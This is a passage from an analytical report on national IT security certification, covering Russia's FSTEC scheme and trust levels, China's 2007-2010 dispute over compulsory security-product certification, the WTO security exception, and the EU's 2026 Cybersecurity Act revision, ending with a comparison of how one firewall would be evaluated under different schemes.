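The Russian scheme started from an American model. In 1992, three years before the scheme existed, Russian authorities issued requirements for protecting computers against unauthorized access, including rules for how a system identifies users and controls what they may open. *Russian IT Security Certification Scheme*, by Barabanov, Markov and Tsirlov, traces these requirements to the approach of the Orange Book, the US Defense Department's 1980s criteria for grading the security of computer systems.

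Requirements for firewalls followed in 1997. The document most characteristic of the Russian approach came in 1999 and set out how laboratories should search for undeclared capabilities. It called for static analysis, in which evaluators examine source code without running it, and dynamic analysis, in which they observe the program as it runs.

These documents left a large gap, because if a product was neither a firewall nor an access control system, a laboratory tested it against specifications that the developer had written. Two similar products could therefore face quite different tests. Barabanov and colleagues write that FSTEC turned to the Common Criteria to make results repeatable and increase confidence in certificates. Members of the Arrangement gave much the same reasons for moving towards detailed profiles.

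The change was slow. In 2002 Russian authorities approved translations of the three parts of the Common Criteria and the accompanying evaluation method. Russia also adopted the corresponding ISO texts as national standards, including the guide to writing Protection Profiles and security targets. But laboratories kept relying on the older documents, and Barabanov and colleagues describe the 2002 work as a first attempt.

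FSTEC began to apply the Common Criteria approach systematically in 2012, starting with intrusion detection systems and antivirus software. For each type of product, it now sets several protection classes, of which class 6 is the least demanding, and writes a Protection Profile for each class. FSTEC therefore sets the minimum claims for a product, so the developer cannot choose a convenient list. The American scheme also requires approved profiles, but FSTEC writes its own for Russia alone, so they are not the collaborative profiles that allow recognition above EAL 2.

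The Bank of Russia also adopted the format, publishing a Protection Profile in 2021 for software used by banks and other financial companies. The translated standard attracted wider interest too. FSBI RST's *Most popular December standards* (2020), from the Russian institute that distributes national standards, ranked the 2013 Russian edition of Part 3, on assurance requirements, first among the documents customers requested that month.

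### The scheme in 2014

Barabanov, Markov and Tsirlov presented their account at the Common Criteria community's annual conference, held in New Delhi in September 2014. All three worked for NPO Echelon, a Moscow testing laboratory whose customers included Microsoft, IBM, Symantec and Huawei. They had a commercial interest in the scheme, but they also knew firsthand how it worked and were frank about its problems.

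At that time FSTEC had accredited 40 testing laboratories and 9 certification bodies, some commercial and some state-owned. A sponsor, usually the developer, paid for the evaluation. A laboratory carried it out, a certification body confirmed the result, and FSTEC supervised both. On paper, this system divides the work more than CNITSEC does in China.

In practice the roles could overlap. NPO Echelon's *The Federal Service for Technical and Export Control (FSTEC) Russian new documents* (2014) mentions that the company's specialists worked on certification projects both as experts for a laboratory and as experts for a certification body. An outside inspector would want to see how the scheme prevented them from reviewing their own work, though the overlap does not mean that they did.

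The most common protection class, class 4, covered information that was not a state secret, but its products still had to reach EAL 3. A foreign certificate recognized only at EAL 2 would therefore not have met Russia's requirements for fairly ordinary uses, even without the source-code review.

Foreign companies were nevertheless the first to pass under the new rules, and Barabanov and colleagues name McAfee and Trend Micro among them. NPO Echelon's list of early tests includes McAfee's Network Security Platform, an intrusion detection system, and its Web Gateway, which Echelon tested as antivirus protection. Both were evaluated for class 5. Continent, a Russian product, was tested for the stricter class 3 in intrusion detection.

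The foreign companies had already written much of the necessary documentation for Common Criteria evaluations elsewhere, so the shared standard saved them work in Russia even though Russia did not recognize their certificates. Russian developers had to produce unfamiliar kinds of evidence that overlapped little with the documents Russian standards already required, and FSTEC gave them no procedures to follow. Barabanov and colleagues expected certification to cost domestic developers more.

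Foreign developers still had to undergo a Russian examination. Barabanov and colleagues reported that more leading foreign developers were giving Russian laboratories access to source code, and they expected the trend to continue. The new rules also required a search for vulnerabilities in every protection class. This search had been optional under the older documents, and only enthusiasts had done it. Echelon said it found vulnerabilities in half the products it tested under the new rules.

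Microsoft's experience shows that access to the Russian market was possible earlier too. In October 2011 the security site Anti-Malware.ru reported that the company's products had received new certificates. The head of a Russian firm involved in the certification said that customers could use the products to process confidential information and personal data in line with Russian law.

### From application to certificate

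FSTEC's Order No. 55 took effect in August 2018 and, as amended up to September 2022, sets out the certification procedure in detail. It covers products that protect state secrets, restricted information held by the state, and personal data, so the scheme applies well beyond classified networks.

The applicant may be the manufacturer, a government body or another organization that plans to use the product. The applicant identifies the type of product and the requirements that apply, prepares samples and documents, and finds an accredited laboratory willing to do the work. A manufacturer also needs the appropriate FSTEC licence. An applicant that does not own the rights to the product must show an agreement with the owner covering certification and technical support. The application and supporting documents must be in Russian.

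FSTEC has 15 calendar days to consider the application. It can refuse if its vulnerability database lists a flaw in the product, or if another authorized agency has reported a threat connected with the product's use. If FSTEC proceeds, it names a laboratory and a certification body, and the applicant signs contracts with both. FSTEC accredits these organizations under rules it issued in Order No. 33 of 2015.

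The laboratory next selects a sample that matches what customers will receive and records checksums of its software, which are short values calculated from the files that change if anyone alters the files. Within 20 days the laboratory writes a test programme, which the applicant and the certification body must approve. Experts from the certification body may attend the tests.

Order No. 55 requires all certification tests to take place in Russia, at the laboratory or on the premises of the applicant or manufacturer. To protect its secrets, a foreign supplier may choose to show its documentation only at the test site instead of sending it to the laboratory. It could not, however, meet the requirement by letting Russian evaluators read its code in a secure room in California.

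According to *FSTEK Certification*, a guide by the Russian testing laboratory IBTrans, applicants should have the source code and a stable version of the software ready before approaching the laboratory. The price and duration depend partly on how much code there is. Evaluators study the documents, record the initial state of the software, and carry out static and dynamic analysis. If a foreign organization helped to develop the product, FSTEC also has to approve the test programme.

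The laboratory examines both the product and how the applicant will support it. If the product will stay in production, the laboratory also checks the production process to make sure later copies have the same security functions as the tested sample. For software, this includes checking whether the applicant follows secure development procedures. The 1995 regulation relied more on inspections after certification, and a manufacturer that refused to admit inspectors could lose its certificate.

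After testing, the certification body has up to 45 days to assess the results and write an expert opinion. FSTEC then has 30 days to examine the file. It can issue the certificate or return the material for correction, but it must refuse if the expert opinion is negative. The time limits for the whole procedure, excluding contracting and testing, add up to about 140 days if no corrections are needed. A certificate lasts no more than five years.

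Order No. 55 also covers changes to certified products, since a certificate describes only one version. A developer that adds or changes a security function normally has to involve a laboratory again. When an update fixes a vulnerability, however, the certificate holder must send it to customers before it is tested. This is sensible, since customers would otherwise run software with a known vulnerability while they waited. But the update could itself contain a hidden function, and the laboratory would see it only after the update had been sent out.

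Since September 2022, developers whose secure development process is separately certified have been allowed to do their own testing, even of changes to security functions. The Russian company InfoTeCS holds certificate No. 4 of this kind, which FSTEC issued in April 2025 and reissued in August 2026, according to CNews. FSTEC's system was originally built around laboratory tests of finished products, and it is thus starting to rely partly on how a company writes software.

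### Trust levels and the old assurance scale

Since 2018, FSTEC has used its own scale of trust levels, which set how thoroughly a developer must document and support a product and how thoroughly a laboratory must test it. FSTEC reissued the rules in June 2020 as *Требования по безопасности информации, устанавливающие уровни доверия* (2020), approved by Order No. 76. That order replaced Order No. 131 of July 2018 at the start of 2021.

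The six levels run from 6, the lowest, to 1, the highest, which is the reverse of EAL numbering. FSTEC's public extract gives the requirements for levels 6, 5 and 4. The order also applies to products that protect state secrets, so levels 3 to 1 are presumably for those products.

| Trust level | Where products at this level may serve | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Category 3 critical infrastructure; class 3 government systems | Design documents down to individual modules; tests of all security interfaces; a search for vulnerabilities and undeclared capabilities |
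| 5 | Category 2 critical infrastructure; class 2 government systems | Also source code and hardware diagrams; a warning to users within 72 hours of discovering a flaw and a remedy within 60 days |
| 4 | Category 1 critical infrastructure; class 1 government systems | Also a mathematically proven security model, the hardware's design code and an analysis of covert channels; a warning to users within 48 hours |

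Category 1 and class 1 cover the most important systems in the table. A covert channel passes information through a part of a system not meant for communication, for instance by hiding it in stored data.

Some of the requirements are strict. At level 4, the developer has to prove mathematically that the product's security model meets its stated conditions, and to write the model so that someone else can check the proof. On the international scale, formal work of this kind appears only near the top. At level 6, however, the design documents do not have to include source code, so the Russian argument about hidden functions fully applies only at level 5 and the stricter levels above it.

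Even at level 5, the developer may leave out the source code of third-party components that do not affect security functions. If information about a third-party component is missing, the developer must block any harm it might do and may reverse-engineer it to learn what it contains.

For a company seeking an FSTEC certificate, trust levels have replaced EALs. Every certification that FSTEC organizes must now confirm compliance with a trust level. A class 4 product, which had to reach EAL 3 in 2014, now has to meet trust level 4. But Order No. 76 does not abolish EALs or give a conversion between the two scales, and the Russian translation of the Common Criteria remains a separate text. Tech in Japan's *Review of changes in the 17th order of the FSTEC*, a translated commentary on the rules for government systems, warns readers not to confuse the two scales.

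Many of the requirements still resemble the assurance part of the Common Criteria, such as those on the functional specification, change control and correction of flaws. Someone who knows one system could follow the other. This similarity is not enough to compare results, because the extract assigns software tests for undeclared capabilities to numbered "control levels" without describing them. An outside government could not tell from the published rules how thoroughly a laboratory had tested for such capabilities.

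Order No. 76 also sets requirements for where hardware comes from. Since January 2022, the hardware platform of a product at level 5 or above has had to be listed in the state register of Russian electronics. For level 4, the same rule is due to extend to processors, memory, network cards and graphics adapters in January 2028. A foreign chip cannot be listed as a Russian product even if a laboratory examines it and finds no dangerous components. The requirement may reduce dependence on foreign supplies, but it has little to do with finding hidden functions.

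### What falls to the FSB

FSTEC shares responsibility for security reviews with other agencies. Recorded Future explains that the Federal Security Service (FSB), Russia's domestic security and counterintelligence agency, reviews cryptographic products. The FSB also has its own certification system for tools that protect state secrets. Nikolai Patrushev, then the FSB's director, approved that system in FSB Order No. 564 of 1999. The Ministry of Defence also runs reviews. Echelon had accreditation from all three agencies.

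Russia's agencies divide certification by function, so one product can fall under more than one of them. Continent, the Russian product in Echelon's list, is an encryption system, but Echelon tested it under FSTEC's rules for intrusion detection. An FSTEC certificate for intrusion detection would not cover the quality of the encryption. A government that wanted to recognize Russian findings would therefore have to deal with the FSB as well as FSTEC, and it would face a similar split in China, where cryptography also has a separate regulator.

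### Restrictions since 2022

The legal basis for excluding foreign products predates the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. In August 2021 FSTEC added a paragraph to Order No. 55 that bars certification of foreign security tools whose use in Russia is restricted or prohibited by Russian law. At the time, the paragraph's effect depended on what restrictions other authorities imposed.

Western companies then began leaving the market. Microsoft suspended new sales in Russia in March 2022, after similar decisions by Cisco, SAP, Intel and others, according to ITPro's *Microsoft suspends sales in Russia amid mass tech boycott*. Cisco said it was stopping all business operations there, including services.

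For certified products, losing services mattered more than losing sales. Under Order No. 55, FSTEC suspends a certificate when the end of technical support could leave a product short of the security requirements. The suspension may last up to 90 days, during which the holder must stop producing and selling the product. If support does not resume by the deadline, FSTEC terminates the certificate. A foreign supplier that withdrew its engineers and updates could therefore lose its certificate even if the laboratory's original findings were still correct.

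The withdrawals gave the Russian side a better argument than it had in 2014. Evaluators can examine code for hidden functions, but they cannot tell whether a supplier will still provide updates after a political break. Russian agencies that had relied on Western products had now experienced that risk directly. The withdrawals followed Russia's own invasion, which affects who was to blame, but an unsupported firewall is still a security risk to the agency using it.

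On 1 May 2022 President Vladimir Putin signed Decree No. 250, which barred state bodies and many companies from using information security tools from "unfriendly" countries starting in 2025, according to CGTN's *Putin signs decree on additional measures for Russia's information security* (2022). *New Requirements for the Information Security* (2022), by the lawyers Zubareva and Ayrapetov, lists the organizations under the decree, which include federal and regional authorities, state corporations, strategic enterprises, companies of systemic importance to the economy, and operators of critical information infrastructure.

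Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Putin bans Russian state bodies from using data protection software* (2022) names the United States, the United Kingdom, all EU states, Japan, South Korea and Singapore among the unfriendly countries. Of the 18 countries that now issue certificates under the Recognition Arrangement, 14 are on the list, and India, Malaysia, Qatar and Turkey are not. China is not on the list either, so the decree itself does not exclude Chinese security tools, but they would still need to pass Russian tests where certification is compulsory.

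In 2014 McAfee could open its product to a Russian laboratory and apply for a certificate. The 2021 amendment and the 2022 decree together make a restriction on a tool's use enough to prevent certification. If FSTEC applies its rule as written, an American security tool can no longer enter the procedure, even if its supplier is willing to show the source code. The argument about undeclared capabilities justifies a demanding examination, but a ban by country needs other grounds, such as the fear that suppliers will withdraw support or send harmful updates.

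Russia has found it harder to replace foreign software in general. The government wanted critical infrastructure to switch to Russian software by 1 January 2025, but *От первого дедлайна к новому графику* (ComNews, 2026) reports that the deadline did not lead to full replacement. Decree No. 1522 of 14 November 2026 sets a new timetable. It covers all kinds of programs and databases at significant critical infrastructure sites, so it is much broader than the ban on security tools.

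The basic deadline for switching critical information infrastructure to Russian software is now 1 September 2028, according to Kommersant's *Правительство определило порядок перехода КИИ на российское ПО* (2026). Operators may have until January 2031 if they sign a development contract for the site by January 2028 and complete a designated major project by March 2028. If such a project is under way but unfinished by then, they have until January 2036. The 2036 date also applies to all sites in category 3, the least critical. CNews' report on the delay noted that officials in 2022 had expected the switch to take two years and that operators had still not made it.

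The long extensions suggest that the government accepts continued use of foreign software that is hard to replace, despite the security case against it. The government also wants more information about what operators use. Owners of critical infrastructure will have to report every year, and FSTEC will receive data about their systems, according to SecurityLab's *Даже 99% российского ПО недостаточно. Сведения об объектах КИИ передадут во ФСТЭК* (2026).

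FSTEC still certifies products, many of them from Russian suppliers. In November 2026 the Russian company Ideco announced that its firewall had been certified in the highest protection class for multifunction firewalls, according to CNews' *Ideco NGFW получил сертификат ФСТЭК по высшему классу защиты* (2026). But a certificate may no longer be enough for a buyer. The Russian security supplier Rubikon wrote in an October 2026 company blog that, under guidance FSTEC issued in April, inspectors also ask whether a tool suits the threats its owner has identified. Rubikon was advertising a webinar on the change, so it had a reason to overstate it.

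## Whether national certification is a security measure or a trade barrier

A supplier with a Common Criteria certificate from Germany or the United States must pay for a second evaluation wherever China or Russia makes its own certification compulsory. It has to wait for the result and may have to show design documents or source code to a laboratory that answers to the Chinese or Russian government. Foreign companies and their governments have long argued that such rules protect local industry more than they protect networks. The same rule can do both, since a test that detects insecure firewalls also keeps foreign firewalls off the market until testing is finished.

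### The complaint against a second certification

The delay usually matters more than the fee. A leaked 2008 cable from the US Embassy in Beijing cites estimates by American congressional auditors that testing of this kind takes 4 to 24 months and costs $80,000 to $350,000. A large company can afford the fee, but a firewall that reaches China two years late has to compete with newer local products. A small supplier may not seek certification at all.

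*China's Transitional Review Mechanism* (2007), a submission by the European Communities (now the EU) to the World Trade Organization (WTO), described how costs built up under China Compulsory Certification, the country's general product-safety mark. Chinese auditors had to inspect the factory, and their travel accounted for much of the inspection's cost. Communications equipment could need three partly overlapping approvals. Chinese law appeared to let foreign-owned bodies issue the certificates, but in practice only Chinese-owned ones qualified.

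Local firms also had more say in the rules. In their 2008 submission, *China's Transitional Review Mechanism*, the European Communities objected that foreign-owned companies could observe but not vote in the committees that wrote China's national standards. In January 2009, China began letting these companies vote if the committee's chair agreed.

The third complaint concerned trade secrets. European officials wrote that companies could not give a foreign certification body the proprietary information China wanted, because their business depended on that information. The officials cited a clause in the WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade that protects legitimate commercial interests during product testing.

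Cost and delay are weak evidence of protectionism on their own. A Chinese firewall maker needs the same Chinese certificate, and if it exports, it may also have to pay for a second evaluation abroad. Exporters face a second evaluation between any two countries that don't recognize each other's certificates. The complaints about the rules on voting rights and the ownership of certification bodies are stronger evidence, because those rules treated companies differently according to who owned them.

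### Thirteen products, 2007 to 2010

All these complaints were raised in a dispute that began in August 2007, when CNCA, the Chinese certification regulator, notified the WTO of 13 draft regulations, each covering one type of security product. WTO members have to announce such rules in advance so that others can comment. The products included firewalls, secure routers, anti-spam products, intrusion detection systems, secure databases, operating systems for smart card chips, and tools for restoring damaged websites. The drafts would have barred suppliers from selling any of these products in China without certification, even to private companies. A decree of January 2008 set 1 May 2009 as the starting date.

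American industry associations sent comments to CNCA in October 2007 and again in March and April 2008. Their members said no other market required compulsory assessment on this scale. They objected that the drafts relied only on Chinese standards, some of them apparently out of date, and that every testing laboratory was affiliated with the Chinese government. They also feared having to develop separate product lines for China and the rest of the world.

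The United States raised the matter at the WTO in March 2008, with European support. That May, Timothy Wineland, a deputy assistant US Trade Representative, took the objections to Beijing. The WTO submissions don't record CNCA's reply, so the best account is the US embassy's cable. It gives only the American version of the meetings, but diplomats wrote it to inform Washington rather than to persuade the public, and it reports Chinese concessions as well as refusals.

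Wineland argued that no country required security certification for ordinary commercial products. Liu Weijun, CNCA's chief technical supervisor, answered that information security was in China's economic, social and political interests. He said CNCA had notified the WTO correctly and that the new rules merely extended an existing certification mark of a kind used internationally.

Asked about source code, Liu said that evaluators would review it only above a certain assurance level, as under the Common Criteria. The comparison of evaluation methods was fair, but it did not answer the main objection, because the Common Criteria do not require vendors to obtain a certificate before selling a firewall to a private company.

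Liu's answer was also incomplete. Nine days later Qiang Zhijun, who directed China's encryption regulator, told Wineland that secure databases, operating systems, routers and smart card systems would need a source-code review, apparently at any assurance level. Four dedicated laboratories would do these reviews, which would be in addition to CNCA's own testing. Qiang said suppliers could use foreign public encryption algorithms that passed the tests, but he also said the 13 products were only "the first batch".

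Wineland suggested that the two countries consider discussing the role of the Recognition Arrangement in the medium term. Liu replied that China's requirements already drew in many ways on the international standards behind the Common Criteria. According to the cable, he neither accepted nor refused the talks, and he did not address accepting certificates. The exchange is the closest thing on record to an American approach to China about recognition, but it fell well short of an invitation to join the Arrangement.

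Wineland also warned that publishing final rules with a fixed date would turn a technical disagreement into a political one. A precedent was China's 2003 attempt to require its own encryption for wireless networks under the WAPI standard. China suspended that plan indefinitely after foreign protests. Liu agreed that the talks should stay technical and said CNCA could revise the timetable for products that needed longer.

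By November 2008 the European Communities were asking China not to regulate the information security of commercial and consumer products at all. They called the plan unprecedented in the range of products, the depth of testing and the detail companies would have to disclose, and estimated that certification would take at least 9 to 12 months. They argued that this delay would make the newest security technology reach China late, which would defeat the purpose of the rules. They also doubted that a single set of testable requirements could cover every information security problem.

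Wineland exchanged views on the regulations with Japanese trade officials in Tokyo on 16 May 2008, but the cable does not give their position.

China retreated in two steps. In September 2008 Vice Premier Wang Qishan said that China would delay the final regulations while Chinese and foreign experts discussed possible approaches. On 29 April 2009 three Chinese agencies announced that, from 1 May 2010, certification would be compulsory only for products sold to the government, not for commercial sales. The Office of the US Trade Representative welcomed the change but remained "very concerned" about the procurement rule, which it said was inconsistent with "global norms" (USTR 2009).

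USTR's choice of words may reflect a legal difficulty. WTO rules restrict governments much less when they buy products than when they regulate what others may sell. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade does not cover specifications that governments write for their own purchases, and the WTO agreement on procurement binds only the members that sign it, which China had not. By limiting its rules to procurement, China kept them where its security case was strongest and dropped the part most open to legal challenge.

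The concession was smaller if "government" included state companies. The European Communities' *China's Transitional Review Mechanism* (2009) asked China to confirm that the rules would not cover state-owned firms in energy, telecommunications, banking and insurance. It also raised Chinese encryption rules that the April announcement had not changed. Only approved Chinese companies could make or distribute products whose core function was encryption, and only products made in China could obtain the encryption regulator's certificate, so a foreign encryption supplier could not qualify however good its product was. Government bodies and state companies had to buy certified products.

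Since July 2023, compulsory certification or testing has again applied to commercial sales. The current list, like the 2007 one, includes intrusion detection systems and secure databases. The later rules have a different legal basis, so they were not simply a return to the 2007 plan. Still, foreign pressure seems to have delayed a general requirement for about fourteen years without persuading Beijing that the requirement was wrong.

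### What the WTO's security exception allows

No government asked a WTO panel to rule on the 13-product regulations, so China never had to show that national security justified them. In 2012 Ahrens considered whether China could justify the Multi-Level Protection Scheme on those grounds, and thought the scheme went beyond what normally counts as national security under WTO law.

Ahrens proposed that China either limit level 3 to organizations genuinely important to national security or stop requiring systems at that level to use domestic products. He also wanted more transparent policies and assessment procedures in line with international standards. He feared that a dispute over Chinese rules could force a ruling on how far the security exception reaches, which governments had long avoided. He noted that American hearings on the Chinese suppliers Huawei and ZTE raised a similar problem,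 and called for definitions of security threats that did not discriminate by country.

The security exception for trade in goods is Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. It permits a member to take "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" only if the action concerns nuclear materials or the trade in arms and other goods that supply a military establishment, or is taken in time of war "or other emergency in international relations". The treaty on services contains a parallel exception.

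Under this wording, China could defend rules for military networks fairly easily, but for a civilian system it would have to point to an emergency. Level 3 covers many civilian systems, including some at universities, and China would probably struggle to identify an emergency that requires a university to buy Chinese software.

When Ahrens wrote, a government could still argue that the words "which it considers" left the whole decision to the member concerned, as the United States has long maintained. In April 2019 the first WTO panel to interpret the article rejected this view, in a dispute over Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia. The panel held that it could decide whether an emergency existed, and defined one as armed conflict, latent armed conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. A member could largely define its own essential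 interests, but it had to do so in good faith, and its measures had to be plausibly connected to them. Russia won the dispute because it met these conditions.

Later panels did not always accept a government's security defence. In 2020 a panel accepted that Saudi Arabia's break with Qatar was an emergency, but found no plausible connection between Saudi security and the government's failure to prosecute a pirate broadcaster. In December 2022 panels rejected the American security defence of tariffs on steel and aluminium, and of a rule that goods from Hong Kong be marked with "China" as their origin. They did not consider either situation grave enough to be an emergency.

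These rulings make Ahrens's reading of the law stronger than it was in 2012, although the definition he feared came from a dispute over transit, not Chinese computer standards. They do not make the whole Multi-Level Protection Scheme unlawful. The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade lists national security among the legitimate aims of product rules, so China can grade systems and test products without invoking the exception, provided it treats foreign products equally and restricts trade no more than necessary. It needs the exception for the requirement to use domestic products, which breaks equal treatment. One of Ahrens's proposals would have removed that requirement.

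WTO law offers little practical protection to a supplier shut out of a market today. The United States appealed the 2022 rulings to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had lacked enough members to hear cases since the end of 2019, so the rulings never became binding. A government that loses a security case can block the ruling in the same way.

### The EU's draft and China's complaint

In 2008 European officials criticized China for regulating commercial products in the name of security. The EU has since adopted product security rules in the Cyber Resilience Act, although most manufacturers may assess their own products. In January 2026 the European Commission went further and proposed to exclude some suppliers because of the country they come from.

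The proposal, often called CSA2, would revise the EU's Cybersecurity Act. Besides reforming certification, it would address "non-technical risks", which DLA Piper's *EU Commission looks to strengthen EU cybersecurity resilience and capabilities* (2026) describes as the likelihood that a foreign government will influence a supplier in a way that disrupts a service or compromises a product. This is close to what Beijing means by "controllable", since both concern who can give the supplier orders.

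Article 100 of the draft would let the Commission designate a country as posing cybersecurity concerns. *The CSA2 digital sovereignty or protectionism*, an analysis by the law firm CMS, lists the main criteria: whether the country's laws or practices require companies to report vulnerabilities to the authorities early, whether it offers legal remedies, and whether it tolerates or supports hackers. The Commission could then name suppliers with ties to that country as high-risk.

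The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) defines such suppliers to include both companies established in a designated country and companies elsewhere that are controlled by that country or by one of its companies or nationals. A Chinese-owned company would therefore still be covered if it moved its headquarters to Europe.

Hogan Lovells' *EU Cybersecurity Act 2.0 proposal* identifies 18 critical sectors and describes measures ranging from limits on data transfers to full market bans. The law firm calls these unprecedented trade restrictions in a cybersecurity law. Mobile operators would have up to 36 months to remove listed suppliers' components from key parts of their networks, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026).

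China made the same argument against the EU that foreign governments had earlier made against China. At a WTO meeting in May 2026, Chinese representatives called the EU's criteria arbitrary. *China Raises Concerns Over EU Cybersecurity Act Revision and Industrial Accelerator Act* (Feng, 2026) reported that they cited two basic WTO rules. The most-favoured-nation rule requires a member to treat all other members alike, and the national treatment rule requires it to treat foreign products no worse than domestic ones. They also said the EU had too little justification for invoking the security exception. China's commerce ministry had already asked the Commission to delete the provisions on countries and non-technical risks, and had threatened countermeasures.

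China returned to the subject in June at the WTO's Council for Trade in Services, where it described the EU measures as industrial protection in disguise, according to *WTO: China slams EU's revised Cybersecurity Act* (Kanth, 2026). China argued that the draft would break European commitments to open markets for software, data processing and computer repair services, because designated suppliers could no longer maintain equipment in the sectors concerned. At the same meeting, members reviewed complaints about China's own cybersecurity measures.

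The legal argument has some force, because the panel rulings that weakened China's potential defence of the Multi-Level Protection Scheme also weakened the EU's defence of country designations. If the EU had to rely on the security exception, it would need to show an emergency in its relations with China. The Hong Kong ruling suggests that poor relations alone would not be enough, though evidence of state-backed attacks on European infrastructure might be.

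China's complaint is less convincing as a statement of principle. In January 2026, Beijing reportedly issued an instruction against named American and Israeli suppliers, so it was using at home the same method it was objecting to in Geneva.

European governments had doubts too. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), a progress report from May, records that member states wanted a clearer method for identifying high-risk suppliers. Several asked the Council's lawyers whether the draft had a sound legal basis, since the Commission relied on the EU's power to regulate its internal market. The Dutch justice minister told parliament in June that the criteria and procedures were not clear or detailed enough, according to Xinhua's *EU cybersecurity revision could cost the Netherlands up to 2.2 bln euros* (2026). European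 industry was torn between wanting one EU system and fearing how officials might use it. BusinessEurope's *Cybersecurity Act II* (2026) preferred a common approach to 27 national ones but asked for stronger legal safeguards.

Replacing equipment would also be expensive, though the estimates come from interested parties. The China Chamber of Commerce to the EU and the accounting firm KPMG put the loss at €367.8 billion over five years if the EU forced companies to replace Chinese suppliers. A report for the Netherlands China Business Council estimated that Dutch businesses would lose between €290 million and €2.2 billion in the first year, a range wide enough to show that the cost is very uncertain. Some countries do have a lot to replace. Huawei equipment was still in about 60% of Germany's 5G radio sites in late 2024, according to The Next Web's *Germany and Spain push back on Brussels’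 plans to ban Huawei gear*.

At the end of November 2026, Politico reported that EU governments had dropped the power to designate countries because they feared Chinese economic retaliation. *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China as cyber security* (Kitson, 2026) reported that regulators would look at individual companies instead and keep the power to ban or remove dangerous equipment. The Chinese chamber of commerce in Brussels welcomed the change. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, thought that refusing to name adversaries could reduce the EU's influence.

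The text is not final. *EU lawmakers plan early 2027 vote on strengthening cybersecurity framework* (Tar and Newman, 2026) gives a provisional timetable in which the Parliament votes in committee in January 2027 and in full session in March, after which Parliament and governments must agree. The change may not help Huawei, because a clean evaluation of its products will not clear the company if officials still judge each company by its exposure to a foreign government. The reported motive also matters for anyone inferring intentions from trade rules. European governments appear to have narrowed the measure because China could hurt them, not because they had decided the risk was smaller.

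### Evidence that would separate protection from security

Every government in these disputes has described its own measures as security and its rivals' as protectionism, so a rule's design is better evidence of its purpose than the government's stated reasons. A security rule should cover the systems where a failure would do serious harm, apply the same test to domestic and foreign products, and allow foreign products that meet the requirements to pass.

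| Measure | Scope | Same test for domestic products? | Could a foreign product pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's 13-product draft, 2007 | All sales, including commercial ones | Yes, as drafted | Yes, if the supplier disclosed enough |
| The same rules after April 2009 | Government purchases, perhaps also state companies | Yes, as drafted | Yes, on the same condition |
| Chinese encryption certification, as Europe described it in 2009 | Products whose core function is encryption | No | No |
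| Multi-Level Protection Scheme, level 3, as Ahrens described it in 2012 | Many civilian systems as well as sensitive ones | No | No, because of the domestic-product requirement |
| EU draft of January 2026 | Key assets in 18 sectors | No, since restrictions depend on foreign ties | Yes, unless the EU had designated its supplier |

The 2007 draft caused the largest dispute, but it was less of a trade barrier than several rules that attracted less attention. Although it was far too broad for its stated purpose, a foreign company could have satisfied it. The encryption rules of the time covered fewer products but excluded foreign ones entirely.

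A formal right to apply does not show that foreign products can pass. Results by country of origin would be better evidence, including how many foreign suppliers applied, how many failed and why. In Russia, McAfee and Trend Micro were among the first to pass FSTEC's new rules, which suggests that the scheme was then a real test. All 35 products on China's first "safe and reliable" list came from Chinese developers. That may point to discrimination, but it is hard to tell without knowing whether any foreign company applied.

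Unequal treatment does not prove protectionism either. A rule that guards against a foreign government ordering a supplier to send a harmful update has to treat suppliers differently based on their origin. How a government treats companies from third countries helps show whether its motive is security or protectionism, because a government that fears one rival has no reason to exclude everyone else's products unless it also wants to help its own industry.

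By this measure, the EU draft looks more like a security rule than its critics suggest, since South Korean and American suppliers could still sell, although Nokia and Ericsson would also gain from Huawei's absence. China's instruction not to use American and Israeli software could also reflect fear of those states, or retaliation against them. Its old level 3 requirement, however, excluded German and Japanese products as well as American ones. Russia requires the hardware in some certified products to be listed in a register of Russian electronics. This excludes even Chinese equipment, so it is easier to explain as industrial policy.

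## Whether a shared standard gives comparable assurance

If China, Russia and the members of the Recognition Arrangement all evaluate products against the same criteria, they should be able to accept each other's results on technical grounds, whatever their political differences. To test this claim with one product, suppose a company submits the same version of its office firewall to a member of the Arrangement for evaluation at EAL 2, to FSTEC in Russia, and in China to both CNITSEC and a body that certifies security products before sale.

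### One firewall, four procedures

For the EAL 2 evaluation, the company would have to choose a member such as India, because the American scheme evaluates products only against approved profiles. The laboratory receives the firewall, its security target and its manuals. It also receives a description of the interfaces to the security functions, a basic design that divides the product into subsystems, and the developer's test records, but not the source code.

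The evaluators repeat some of the developer's tests and add their own. They then look for weaknesses and check whether the firewall withstands an attacker with "basic" attack potential, a rating that combines the time, skill and equipment an attack would require. The November 2022 text on the Common Criteria Portal recommends EAL 2 for buyers who need low to moderate assurance, for instance when evaluators have limited access to the developer.

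FSTEC would first classify the firewall by where it sits. Its April 2016 notice lists five types: those for the physical edge of a network, logical boundaries within it, single computers, web servers and industrial control networks. The company's firewall is the first type, which FSTEC accepts only as hardware and software together. The company would then pick a protection class that suits its customers. The Russian supplier Ideco certified its firewall in class 4, which is high enough for the most important government systems that hold no state secrets.

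Class 4 requires trust level 4, so the Russian laboratory receives far more material than the Indian one, including the source code. Under Order No. 76, the developer's tests must cover every module that performs a security function. The manufacturer and the laboratory each search for vulnerabilities and undeclared capabilities, and the laboratory also compares the circuit boards with their diagrams. The customer receives checksums of the installed files to confirm that the delivered software matches the certified version.

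CNITSEC's EAL 2 evaluation is much closer to the Indian one. CNITSEC's *分级文档编写指南 EAL2* (2017), a guide for applicants, requires the same documents as the international EAL 2 package, item by item. The package's only other components, independent testing and vulnerability analysis, are the evaluators' work. CNITSEC also asks applicants for at least two units of the product for testing. China's 2020 national firewall standard uses the same scale, with assurance requirements that correspond to EAL 2 for basic firewalls and to an extended EAL 4 for enhanced ones.

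The two schemes can also differ in how much of a product they evaluate, which the list of documents does not show. CNITSEC's guide for applicants says that the evaluated product usually excludes all hardware and the underlying operating system, though this depends on the type of product. CNITSEC might therefore certify only the firewall's software, while FSTEC would insist on examining the whole device. A foreign buyer would need to read the security target to find out what the evaluators had examined.

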